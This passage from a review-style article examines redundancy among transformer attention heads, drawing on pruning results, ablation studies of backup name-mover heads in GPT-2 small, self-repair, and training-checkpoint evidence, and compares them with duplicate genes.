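Removing both A and B raises the loss nearly twenty times as much as the two separate removals combined. The loss is almost flat while the lead is large, so the model can lose either head's contribution with little effect, but not both. This can happen even if neither head changes its behavior when the other is removed.

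Removing any one of the four heads has the same effect on accuracy, although A and B are redundant and C and D are idle. The loss differs slightly depending on which head is removed, but the difference would be hard to detect in noisy data, and even smaller if A and B were stronger.

The importance score that Michel and colleagues used to rank heads has the same weakness. They multiplied each head's output by a factor $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact model, and measured how sensitive the loss is to it:

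$$I_h=\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|.$$

For A and B this is $4/(1+e^{8})$, or about 0.0013, and for C and D it is zero. A ranking computed once on the intact model would therefore put all four near the bottom, and pruning from the bottom could remove both A and B.

Removing heads in pairs would reveal the difference, but BERT's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads form 719,400. Three or more heads can also be redundant with one another, in which case removing any two of them may do no harm.

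Livertovsky and colleagues avoid testing every combination by grouping similar heads. They describe each head by how its attention patterns differ between classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews. They keep the most important head from each group and train the pruned model further. On two language tasks, this method outperformed the methods it was compared with, especially when few heads remained. It would keep only one of A and B if the two had similar attention patterns. But the description leaves out what a head writes to the residual stream. The method could therefore also group two heads that attend to the same word but write different information, and the further training may hide this mistake.

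The example also covers only one kind of text. Head C might close brackets in computer code, so that it would matter for code but not for novels. Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time again on text from a different source, and found that the effects on the two test sets had a correlation above 0.5. So a head's importance partly carries over to other text, at least when the task stays the same.

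### When the remaining heads can adapt

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) let the model adjust as it lost heads. They studied the 48 encoder heads of smaller translation models and first worked out what some of them did. Positional heads put their strongest attention on a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. One first-layer head attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Several heads tracked the same grammatical relation, which suggests some redundancy.

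They then multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates:

$$L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_h P(g_h\neq 0).$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. The gates varied randomly during training but settled almost fully open or almost fully closed. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's weights at the same time but held the decoder's weights fixed, so that the decoder could not take over the work of removed heads.

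An English–Russian translation model pruned to 10 of its 48 encoder heads stayed within 0.15 BLEU points of its full score. On film subtitles, which are easier to translate, a model needed only 4 heads to stay within 0.25 points. Positional and syntactic heads survived longest, and a model with 17 heads still had all the roles Voita and colleagues had identified. As more heads were pruned, some functions moved to the remaining heads. For example, positional heads also began to track grammatical relations.

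This is the reverse of subfunctionalization, because one head ends up with jobs that separate heads used to do. If further training can merge the jobs of two heads, their division of labour also fails Birchler's requirement that a return to a single copy be impossible.

Such merging also makes the surviving heads harder to interpret. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) distinguishes a head's importance when all other heads stay fixed, as in the experiments by Michel and colleagues, from its importance when the others can adapt. If the other heads change too much, the surviving heads no longer correspond one to one to the originals, so the 10 that survive may not be the 10 that mattered most before pruning.

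Which heads are removed may hardly matter if the model is retrained enough afterward. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) removed heads at random and then trained the models further. Removing 60% of the heads from translation models lowered their BLEU scores by at most 0.15 points. Removing half of BERT's heads lowered its accuracy by less than 1% on average. In the translation models, sparing the layers where Voita and colleagues had found the most important heads was not consistently better than targeting those layers.

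However, Budhraja and colleagues targeted layers and chose heads at random within them, so they didn't test what happens if a model loses exactly its specialized heads. In BERT, pruning the middle layers did more damage than pruning the same number of top and bottom layers in 14 of 16 comparisons. The surviving heads' weights changed by similar amounts throughout the model, which Budhraja and colleagues interpret as evenly shared compensation. But similar changes in weights don't show that the heads compensated equally.

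Random pruning without retraining is far more destructive. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at random and left the other weights unchanged. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 10 to 147. Part of the redundancy that Budhraja and colleagues found therefore seems to come from the model relearning lost functions, rather than from spare copies that were ready to use.

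The immediate damage from an intervention can even be a misleading guide to the damage that remains after retraining. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, replaced heads' attention patterns with fixed averages instead of removing the heads. Such a head's attention pattern no longer depends on the text, but the head still passes on information, and its value and output weights continue to be trained. Halfway through training a model with 144 heads, they compared two ways of choosing 36 heads for this treatment. One selected the heads whose attention varied least between texts. The other selected the heads whose replacement changed the direction of the residual stream least, and this measure better predicted the harm from replacing a single head.

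The second set also raised perplexity less at first, by 4.1% compared with 5.1% for the first set. But after the remaining half of training, the increase was larger for the second set, at 0.79% compared with 0.67%. Replacing the heads together also raised perplexity by more than the sum of their separate effects. Heads that the second measure favoured raised it by only 0.033% each on average when replaced separately, which would come to about 1.2% for 36 heads. Li and colleagues think that interactions between heads, later adaptation or both could explain the reversal. The comparison comes from a single training run, so it shows that the set with the smaller initial increase can end up with the larger one, but not how often this happens.

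Adaptation helped considerably. Fixing a quarter of the heads between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised the final perplexity by about 0.7%, compared with 8.2% for fixing a quarter after training had finished.

### Heads that are idle on some text

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) explain how a head can add almost nothing to the residual stream even though its attention weights must sum to one. The head directs nearly all its attention to the first token of the text, whose value vector has become very small. These two changes reinforce each other during training. A small value vector lets the head attend to the first token with little effect on its output, and more attention to that token shrinks the value vector further. This gives an ordinary head much the same ability to switch off that Sagitova and colleagues provided by modifying softmax.

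Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer with one attention head on sequences of characters. After most characters, the probabilities for the next one depended on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters, the model had to repeat the character before the trigger. The head was active only on the triggers. Setting its output to zero ruined the copying but left the other predictions unaffected.

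They found similar behaviour in Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights. One of its heads is active on computer code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia articles.

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how common inactive heads are in 14 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They compared 12 measures of inactivity by setting the least active heads to zero and measuring the models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On average, they could set about 12% of a model's heads to zero and keep its accuracy within 1% of the original, with a range of about 6% to 21%.

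The best measure for most models was the size of a head's output relative to other heads in the same layer. Looking only for heads that attend mostly to the first token would have identified fewer than 5%. Whether an attention pattern looks dormant or busy is thus an unreliable sign of whether the head is dormant, since a head with a busy pattern may be reading only small vectors.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues silenced all the selected heads at once, so silencing a redundant pair like A and B would probably have lowered accuracy. But they selected the heads separately for each input. A head that is idle on every input would be selected every time, so by this measure, permanently idle heads make up at most about 12% of the total on average. The real share could be much lower if different heads are idle on different inputs, or higher if some heads write large vectors that later layers don't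 use.

A head that is idle on some text resembles a gene that an organism needs only under certain conditions. Some of the quieter gene copies in the yeast survey by Kuzmin and colleagues seem to be genes of this kind.

### Gains from removing heads

Some models improve when they lose a head. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed single heads from four layers of four language models and tested them on 500 mathematics problems. In three of the models, removing one particular head in the first layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. But many removals did no harm, and some helped. In one small mathematics model, removing a head in layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%.

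The largest gains are probably exaggerated, because Nguyen and colleagues picked the best of many heads using the same problems on which they measured the gain. Suppose a category has 40 questions, and 10 of them are so close that any small change to the model turns the answer into a coin toss. The intact model gets 5 of these 10 right, and removing any given head has a 5.5% chance of raising that to at least 8. If researchers try 48 heads, there is a 93% chance that at least one removal does this. Removing that head then appears to improve accuracy by at least 7.5 percentage points, even though the head was harmless.

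Luck may not explain everything, because Nguyen and colleagues also trained a system to choose which heads to remove for each new question, and it generally solved more problems than the usual method of sampling several answers from the intact model. The theory that gradient training suppresses harmful output still allows for heads that do harm on some problems, because training reduces the average loss over all its text. A head can lower that average and still make the model worse at probability problems.

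Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro kept all of GPT-2 XL's weights fixed and learned an on/off switch for each head, with a small penalty for every head left on. When they learned the switches on Wikipedia articles, 729 heads were turned off and the model's perplexity on other Wikipedia articles improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number of heads at random had wrecked the model. Some of the improvement may come from the switches adapting a general model to Wikipedia, so it doesn't show that the 729 heads were useless or harmful in general.

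Two further results suggest that they were not. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro learned the switches on a different benchmark, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, they got a different selection of 558 heads to remove. The heads that were redundant on Wikipedia articles also turned out to matter for reciting training data. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, the intact model reproduced the next 32 exactly for 5,540 passages in their collection. After the Wikipedia-based pruning, it did so for only 473, or 91.5% fewer.

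That percentage overstates how much these heads contributed, because a single wrong token makes a recitation fail. If the chance of getting each token right fell from 99.9% to 93%, the chance of getting 32 in a row would fall from 97% to 10%. The removed heads were probably not specialized for memorization, since the other selection also reduced recitation substantially.

Recitation may instead depend on many heads supporting the same answer. In the intact model, the preferred token led the runner-up by an average of 7.7 points on memorized passages and 2.0 on other text, and more heads focused sharply on the same earlier token during memorized passages. Pruning reduced the lead to 3.9 on memorized passages and 1.8 on other text. This resembles dosage, with recitation needing a larger combined output than ordinary prediction. However, the evidence is correlational and does not show that training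 kept the heads for this purpose.

### Why a prunable head is not a lost one

Estimates of how many heads a model can lose vary mainly because researchers choose the heads differently and allow different amounts of adaptation.

| Study | Choice of heads | Further training | Share removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues, translation | Least important first | None | 20% | Not noticeable |
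| Michel and colleagues, BERT | Least important first | None | 40% | Not noticeable |
| Voita and colleagues | Learned gates | Encoder only | 79% of encoder heads | 0.15 BLEU points |
| Budhraja and colleagues, translation | Random | Yes | 60% | At most 0.15 BLEU points |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Least active on each input | None | 12% on average | Accuracy within 1% |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Learned switches | None | 61% | Perplexity improved |
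| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Random | None | 61% | Perplexity rose from 10 to 147 |

The high pruning figures are better compared with gene knockouts than with yeast's loss of the second copy of 88% of its genes after its genome doubled. Mutation and selection removed those copies, whereas researchers remove the heads in a pruning experiment, just as they delete the genes in a knockout. Yeast can survive the deletion of roughly four in five of its genes, one at a time, in a rich medium. Those genes are dispensable under those conditions, but they are not lost, because they are still in the genome and most of them still work.

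A head has decayed in the same sense only if training itself reduced its output to almost nothing on all kinds of text. The 12% found by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues is a rough upper limit for such heads in the models they tested. Methods that allow retraining or adapt the selection to one benchmark can often remove more than half of a model's heads, although these results mostly come from other models. If the figures are comparable, most prunable heads still produce appreciable output on some text, which makes them more like duplicate genes that persist than genes that are lost.

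Ordinary training also puts little pressure on a model to use fewer heads. Voita and colleagues had to add a penalty for open gates, and without it only weight decay penalizes a spare head. Spare heads may also have been useful earlier in training. When they trained models from scratch with only as many heads as their pruned models had kept, the new models did worse. With 58 of the original 144 heads across the encoder and decoder, the pruned model scored 29.36 BLEU points and the new one 28.95. This fits the idea that extra heads improve the odds of a good random start, in which case a head can help a model learn and still be dispensable at the end of training.

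Pruning a finished model also cannot show whether two redundant heads have performed the same function since early in training or developed it separately. To find out, researchers need measurements taken during training, such as those Michel and colleagues made by pruning a small translation model after successive passes through its training data.

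## Ablation experiments: backup heads as partial copies

Pruning experiments show how many heads a model can lose, but they rarely identify which heads compensate when another is removed. The best evidence of this compensation comes from a task simple enough for researchers to trace most of the heads involved.

### Name movers and their backups

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely mistake is "John", the subject. The model scores every possible next token, and the margin is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. The margin averaged 3.56, and a margin of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

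GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Heads in layers 7 and 8 use this to steer later heads away from "John". Heads called name movers then attend from the end of the sentence to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The three primary name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, counting from zero. On average, 59% of their attention goes to the right name. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the names' scores, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers.

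When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three primaries with averages from sentences about unrelated people, the margin fell by only 5%, as other heads contributed more. They called eight of these heads the backup name movers, but the number depends on a threshold they call arbitrary. They included every head that affected the margin by more than 2% and belonged to no other group.

Only four of the eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the wrong name, and 9.7 attends mainly to the second "John".

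Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the primaries and come before the third, so their outputs are the same whether or not the primaries are there. They are therefore not backup heads in the strict sense, because they cannot respond to the loss of a primary. Their influence on the margin can still change, since later parts of the model may pass on more of what they write.

### Removing primaries and backups together

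Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in July 2026, this time setting the heads' outputs to zero. With no heads removed, the margin on their sentences was 2.57. They compared the drop from removing a whole group with the sum of the drops from removing its heads one at a time.

| Heads removed | Separate drops added up | Drop from joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Three primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 |
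| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined, whereas removing random heads together does roughly as much damage as the sum of their separate removals. As with double deletions in yeast, the overlap is visible only when both partners are missing.

In the earlier example with heads A and B, removing both also did disproportionate harm, but only because the training loss hardly changes while the right word has a large lead. That cannot explain the extra damage here, because the heads' direct contributions to the margin add up, apart from a final rescaling step. Some parts of the model must therefore contribute differently when the primaries are missing.

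Gong and colleagues also measured these direct contributions. In the intact model, the primaries add 2.52 to the margin, the eight backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. Without the primaries, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The backups make up 1.11 of the missing 2.52. The other heads make up 1.17, about half of the total compensation, mostly because they no longer subtract from the margin.

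To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the primaries and froze the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the response helps maintain the margin. But the test isn't specific to backups, because freezing eight heads chosen by another method, none of them documented backups, lowered the margin by 1.36.

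Nor do the eleven heads account for the whole behaviour. About half of the original margin is left when all of them are gone.

### How to find a backup

Gong and colleagues designed a score that finds backups by comparing the effect of removing a head in two situations. Let $z$ be the list of scores the model gives to all possible next tokens, $S$ the set of primaries and $u$ another head. Removing $u$ from the intact model changes the scores by

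$$\delta_u = z-z_{\text{without }u},$$

and removing it when the primaries are already gone changes them by

$$\delta_{u|S}=z_{\text{without }S}-z_{\text{without }S\text{ and }u}.$$

The head's score is the growth in the size of this change:

$$\text{score}(u)=V(\delta_{u|S})-V(\delta_u).$$

$V$ is the variance of the change across tokens, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over sentences. A change that raises every token's score equally should have zero variance, and does, because it does not affect the prediction. A head that matters equally in both situations also scores zero, however important it is.

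A small model shows how a backup can look like an idle head in the intact network. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary works and 0 when it is gone, and let $b$ be the activity of the backup. Suppose the right name's score is

$$q+(1-q)\,b .$$

When $q=1$, the score is 1 whatever the backup does. The score's gradient with respect to $b$ is $1-q$, which is zero here, so neither ablating the backup nor calculating this gradient reveals anything about the backup. When $q=0$, the score is $b$, so it depends only on the backup.

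In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. In the intact model, the figure was 60% for ablating heads one at a time and 67% for the best gradient-based method. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method's figure fell to about 40%, so it depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage this does. However, only four of the method's top eight heads are documented backups.

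Real backups are also easier to detect than the one in the small model. With nothing removed, ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name placed a backup above another head 96% of the time. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the primaries did so 93% of the time. Both methods require some knowledge of the primaries, but neither requires removing them.

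Gong and colleagues then used only the intact model to list heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. They found five, including three documented backups. After the primary heads were removed, freezing heads from this list did more damage than freezing similar heads from the same layers. Resemblance to a name mover therefore predicts which heads will compensate. This is the best evidence that some backups are partial copies in function.

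### Self-repair without dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads arise because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which favors redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout.

They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. Often, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Later layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less when the output of the attention layer that promoted it had been replaced. In the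 middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break parts of a network during training, which would favor backups even without dropout. There is no direct evidence for this.

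The experiment also has limited bearing on individual heads. Removing a whole layer removes all of its heads, including any that could compensate for each other. And as the ablated layer gets deeper, more of the compensation comes from neurons, with almost all of it coming from them at layer 23 of 32.

### How much of self-repair is rescaling

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads in several models on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the amount a head adds directly to the score of the correct next token, minus the drop in that score when they ablated the head. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

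Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's score. For some heads, the direct contribution had no clear relation to how much removing the head lowered that score.

Some of this compensation involves no other head or neuron. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the size of the stream. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If the correct token's score was $\ell$ and the head contributed $d$ of it, the score changes by

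$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell-\frac{S}{S'}\,d .$$

Suppose a token has a score of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head subtracts 0.51 and the rescaling adds 0.30, so the score falls by only 0.21. The rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, and warn that the number is only a rough guide.

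For the name movers, rescaling is a smaller part of the explanation. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling at its original values, the backups kept about 81% of their growth in importance, and the method became better at distinguishing the backups from other heads.

Rushing and Nanda found that neurons that partly cancel a head's output are another source of compensation. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3, because the neuron's subtraction disappears too. A few such neurons often did much of the repair, but they differed from prompt to prompt. In one test, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

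### Heads that copy and heads that stop opposing

The negative name movers work like these cancelling neurons. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them, head 10.7, does. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict that "love" will repeat. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour, copy suppression, accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

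In the sentence about the store, the name movers promote "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. When the name movers are removed, head 10.7 has less to suppress, so the margin partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair by later heads on this task to heads 10.7 and 11.10. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that about half of the compensation comes from outside the eight backups.

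A head that stops opposing a name mover has not taken over the name mover's function. Similarly, a gene that slows a process is not a duplicate of the gene that drives it, even though deleting both may do less harm than deleting only the driver.

McDougall and colleagues found that when the name movers promote a name, negative heads attend to it more and lower its score, while backup heads attend to it less. When backup heads do attend to it, they raise its score. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backups copy more and the negative heads suppress less, and both changes raise the right answer's score.

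This pattern appears in how the name movers' output affects the later heads' queries, so it does not depend on an ablation. The name movers suppress the backups whenever the model is working normally. It is less clear what carries this signal. For most backups, the response hardly depended on the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes the correct name.

### The case against spares that switch on

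In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues challenged the idea that ablation activates anything. They applied their dose scale to GPT-2 small using pairs of sentences that differ only in which name is the right answer. They moved the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their normal values ($\lambda=+1$), through a point where the two heads favour neither name ($\lambda=0$), to their values on the partner sentence ($\lambda=-1$). At each step, they measured how much each of ten heads in layers 10 and 11 contributed to the margin.

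If a backup switches on when a primary fails, its contribution should stay level while the primary's signal is strong and then rise sharply once the signal is weak enough. In seven of the ten heads, the contribution instead rose linearly as the signal faded. Ahmad and colleagues call such heads counterweights and conclude that they already had an effect before the primary failed.

The evidence that the relationship is linear is weaker than the evidence that there is no switch. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to three doses and tested it at two doses in between, where 38 of 40 measurements fell within two standard errors of it. They acknowledge that a gentle curve could have passed the same test. They also studied only ten heads.

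Gong and colleagues reduced the primaries' outputs in steps of 25% and measured the harm from removing a backup at each step. The average harm rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. They describe this as gradual recruitment of backups, but it is what Ahmad and colleagues would predict. McGrath and colleagues also found approximately linear compensation in their much larger model.

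The backups of GPT-2 small therefore seem to be active even without a failure. They are not necessarily just opponents of the primaries, because a "counterweight" is any head with a negative slope $\gamma$ in the equation $E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$. With $\text{own}=0.15$ and $\gamma=-0.05$, a head helps the right answer in both cases, contributing 0.10 normally and 0.15 when the signal is gone. With $\text{own}=0.1$ and $\gamma=-0.9$, a head normally works against the right answer, subtracting 0.8, but adds 0.1 when the signal is gone. One of the seven counterweights is head 10.0, a primary name mover.

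The findings on copy suppression explain why negative heads and backup heads have slopes of the same sign. When the primary heads promote a name more strongly, a negative head attends to it more and lowers its score further, while a backup head attends to it less and raises its score by less. The later head's contribution falls in both cases, so the slope alone cannot distinguish a partial copy from a head that opposes the primaries.

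The score by Gong and colleagues can help here, because it measures whether a head's effect gets larger or smaller. A head that merely opposes less has a smaller effect after the primaries are gone, so its score is negative. If we consider only the margin and treat removal as $\lambda=0$, a counterweight's effect grows when

$$\text{own}>\frac{|\gamma|}{2}.$$

The head that helps in both cases meets this condition, since 0.15 is more than 0.025. The opposing head does not, since 0.1 is less than 0.45. The two papers therefore answer different questions. One finds heads that matter more when the primary heads are removed, and the other shows that these heads' contribution changes gradually rather than switching on.

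### Which backups fit the counterweight account

The seven heads that fit the line are not the seven most convincing backups, since they include only four of the eight backups on the original list. The other three are head 10.0, the negative head 10.7 and head 11.6. Head 11.6 is not on the original list, but Ahmad and colleagues label it a backup, and it is one of the five heads that Gong and colleagues identified by their resemblance to name movers.

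The table combines the descriptions by Wang and colleagues with the slopes measured by Ahmad and colleagues for the eight documented backups.

| Backup | Behaviour on the task | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | Cannot respond |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | −0.004, not distinguishable from zero |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | −0.012, not distinguishable from zero |
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | −0.018 |
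| 10.2 | Copies both names | −0.084 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | −0.018 |
| 11.2 | Favours the wrong name | −0.127 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | Cannot respond |

The heads with the steepest slopes do not behave like name movers. Head 10.7 has a slope of −0.886, seven times steeper than any in the table. Of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, only 10.10 fits the counterweight account, and its slope is small, so the evidence for counterweights is weakest for the heads that look most like copies.

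This does not make the older view tenable, because a head with no slope should not compensate at all, yet Gong and colleagues found that head 10.6's direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the primary heads are removed.

The two experiments may have given different results because they removed different things. Setting a head's output to zero removes all of it, while moving the output to $\lambda=0$ removes only the difference between the two names. What the paired sentences have in common remains, and it might include a signal that some name has already been copied. If head 10.6 responds to that signal, it would react to the first intervention but not the second. This would fit the finding that most backups hardly depend on the part of the output that promotes the right name. But the averages Wang and colleagues used should also preserve some of what the sentences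 have in common, and the backups still responded.

The measurements differ too. Gong and colleagues recorded what head 10.6 adds directly, while Ahmad and colleagues included the reactions of later heads, which may cancel part of that contribution. The zero slopes are also uncertain, because all ten heads passed the test when Ahmad and colleagues used a different reference value. Varying only the common part of the primaries' output would be a good way to settle the matter.

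### How far a backup is a copy

Backup heads attend to the same name as the primary name movers, but less strongly. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups put an average of 19% of their attention on the correct name, compared with 3% for other heads. In the original study, the primary name movers put 59% of their attention on it.

The difference in output is larger. A primary directly adds 0.84 to the margin on average, and a backup only 0.07. Without the primaries, the average backup adds 0.21, a quarter of what a primary normally does. Its contribution to the margin triples, but the overall size of its output grows by only about 15%. The backups must therefore already write a good deal to the residual stream when the primaries are intact, which is another reason not to think of them as dormant. Removing the primaries mainly changes the content of what the backups write.

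Backup heads may normally do much the same job as the primary heads, but on other text. Rushing and Nanda report that on a wider range of text, backup heads sometimes move names even when the primary heads are intact. Backup heads also move names if researchers give them the residual stream as the primary heads read it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the primary heads, which come earlier, usually act on it first and signal that the name has been moved.

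If that is right, a backup such as 10.6 has much of a name mover's ability but seldom uses it in these sentences because it comes later in the network. This explanation may not apply to heads with other functions. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models do not repair the loss of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Gong and colleagues did find some compensation for induction heads, but their score correlated only weakly (0.19) with how much each head compensated, and the correlation was close to zero for the heads that detect repeated names.

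Primaries and backups do not meet Birchler's criteria for a subfunctionalized pair, because on this task their abilities overlap and removing all the primaries or all the backups reduces performance only slightly. They may handle different kinds of text, but showing that would require finding text on which the backups are indispensable.

The four backups that behave like name movers look more like the weaker member of a lopsided pair. They attend to the same name as the name movers and do the same thing with it, but less strongly. However, yeast pairs count as lopsided because one gene has changed more than the other, and a difference in strength between two heads does not show how much either has changed.

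As a group, the eight backup heads best match a set of unrelated parts with overlapping functions. Some copy both names, one favours the wrong name, and two cannot respond to the primaries at all. This resembles Krakauer and Nowak's case of a gene that survives because of its own function and can also compensate for the loss of another. If a head is useful for moving names on other text, training would not have to reward it for being a backup.

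Ablation cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because they differ in their history. Heads 9.9 and 10.6 might both have learned to move names early in training, after which one came to dominate. Head 10.6 might have been the main name mover until another head displaced it, which is plausible because the heads that move names change during training in the Pythia models. Or the two might have learned to move names separately and at different times, much as the worm genes *wrt-3* and *wrt-9* may have come to overlap. All three histories could lead to the same final weights, and every ablation would then give the same result.

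## Training checkpoints: whether heads diverge, persist or decay over time

Researchers can use checkpoints to distinguish training histories that look the same in a finished model. Checkpoints are the closest thing a network has to a fossil record, but each one is a complete model that researchers can run and ablate. Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 published checkpoints each, including one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onward. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the full 143,000 steps cover about 300 billion.

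### When heads become dispensable

Michel and colleagues pruned a small German–English translation model after each epoch, or pass through its training data. Each time, they reranked the heads by importance, removed them in steps of 10%, starting with the least important, and compared the pruned model's BLEU score with that of the intact model from the same epoch.

In the first two epochs, the score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, which suggests that most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch onward, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its score. Michel and colleagues conclude that the distinction between important and unimportant heads forms early in training, but not immediately.

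This is the reverse of what happens to duplicate genes. A new duplicate is usually dispensable at first, and if it survives, it often becomes necessary later. This model's heads started out about equally necessary, and many became dispensable.

The experiment doesn't show why heads became dispensable, because pruning by rank can't distinguish heads that may have gone idle from heads that may have learned the same function. The heads were also ranked again at each epoch, so those that were dispensable at epoch 10 may not be the same ones that were dispensable at epoch 40. A loss of 10–15% of the score is also much larger than the losses Michel and colleagues accepted when they pruned finished models.

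### Several heads learn one job

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, observed redundancy as it formed. They trained small transformers, with two layers of attention heads and no neurons, on a task that an induction head can solve. The model sees two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture that matches one of them, and it has to give the matching label. The labels are random in every sequence, so the model can't memorize them.

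For a long time the model only guessed between the two labels. Then its accuracy rose abruptly from 50% to 99.99%, as the heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label. All eight heads did this to some degree, but head 3 was the first and remained the strongest.

Removing head 3 from the finished model lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other head had almost no effect. When head 3 was the only second-layer head left on, accuracy was about 98%, so the other heads together did roughly as well as head 3 alone. Singh and colleagues describe the heads' effects as additive. Like the self-repair in Chinchilla, this redundancy arose without dropout.

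Retraining the model with all but one second-layer head switched off from the start, once for each head, tested whether it needed so many. Every head learned the task alone, but later than the full set did. Extra heads therefore speed up learning even though one is enough, which fits the results of Voita and colleagues for models trained from scratch.

The heads did not learn independently of each other. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full model, yet it was among the slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that head 3 helped it. One possible reason is that induction heads rely on first-layer heads that copy information from the previous token, and once these have formed for one induction head, others may be able to use them too. The finished model had three previous-token heads, with many-to-many connections to the induction heads. In a separate experiment, Singh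 and colleagues fixed the first layer's copying at its ideal form throughout training, and the abrupt improvement took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000.

The training text also pushes several heads towards the same job. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training samples did most to strengthen one induction head in a Pythia model with 14 million weights. Highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML code, was prominent among them. The same samples had high estimated influence on the model's other induction heads, but about a tenth as much on most heads of other kinds.

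Heads can also start doing the same job late in training. Retrieval heads find a piece of information earlier in a text and copy it. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counts them at 45 checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model. The model had about 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens. The number then rose sharply to between 300 and 449 and stayed in that range until the last checkpoint, at almost 4 trillion tokens. These counts come from a single training run and don't show how many of the heads could replace one another.

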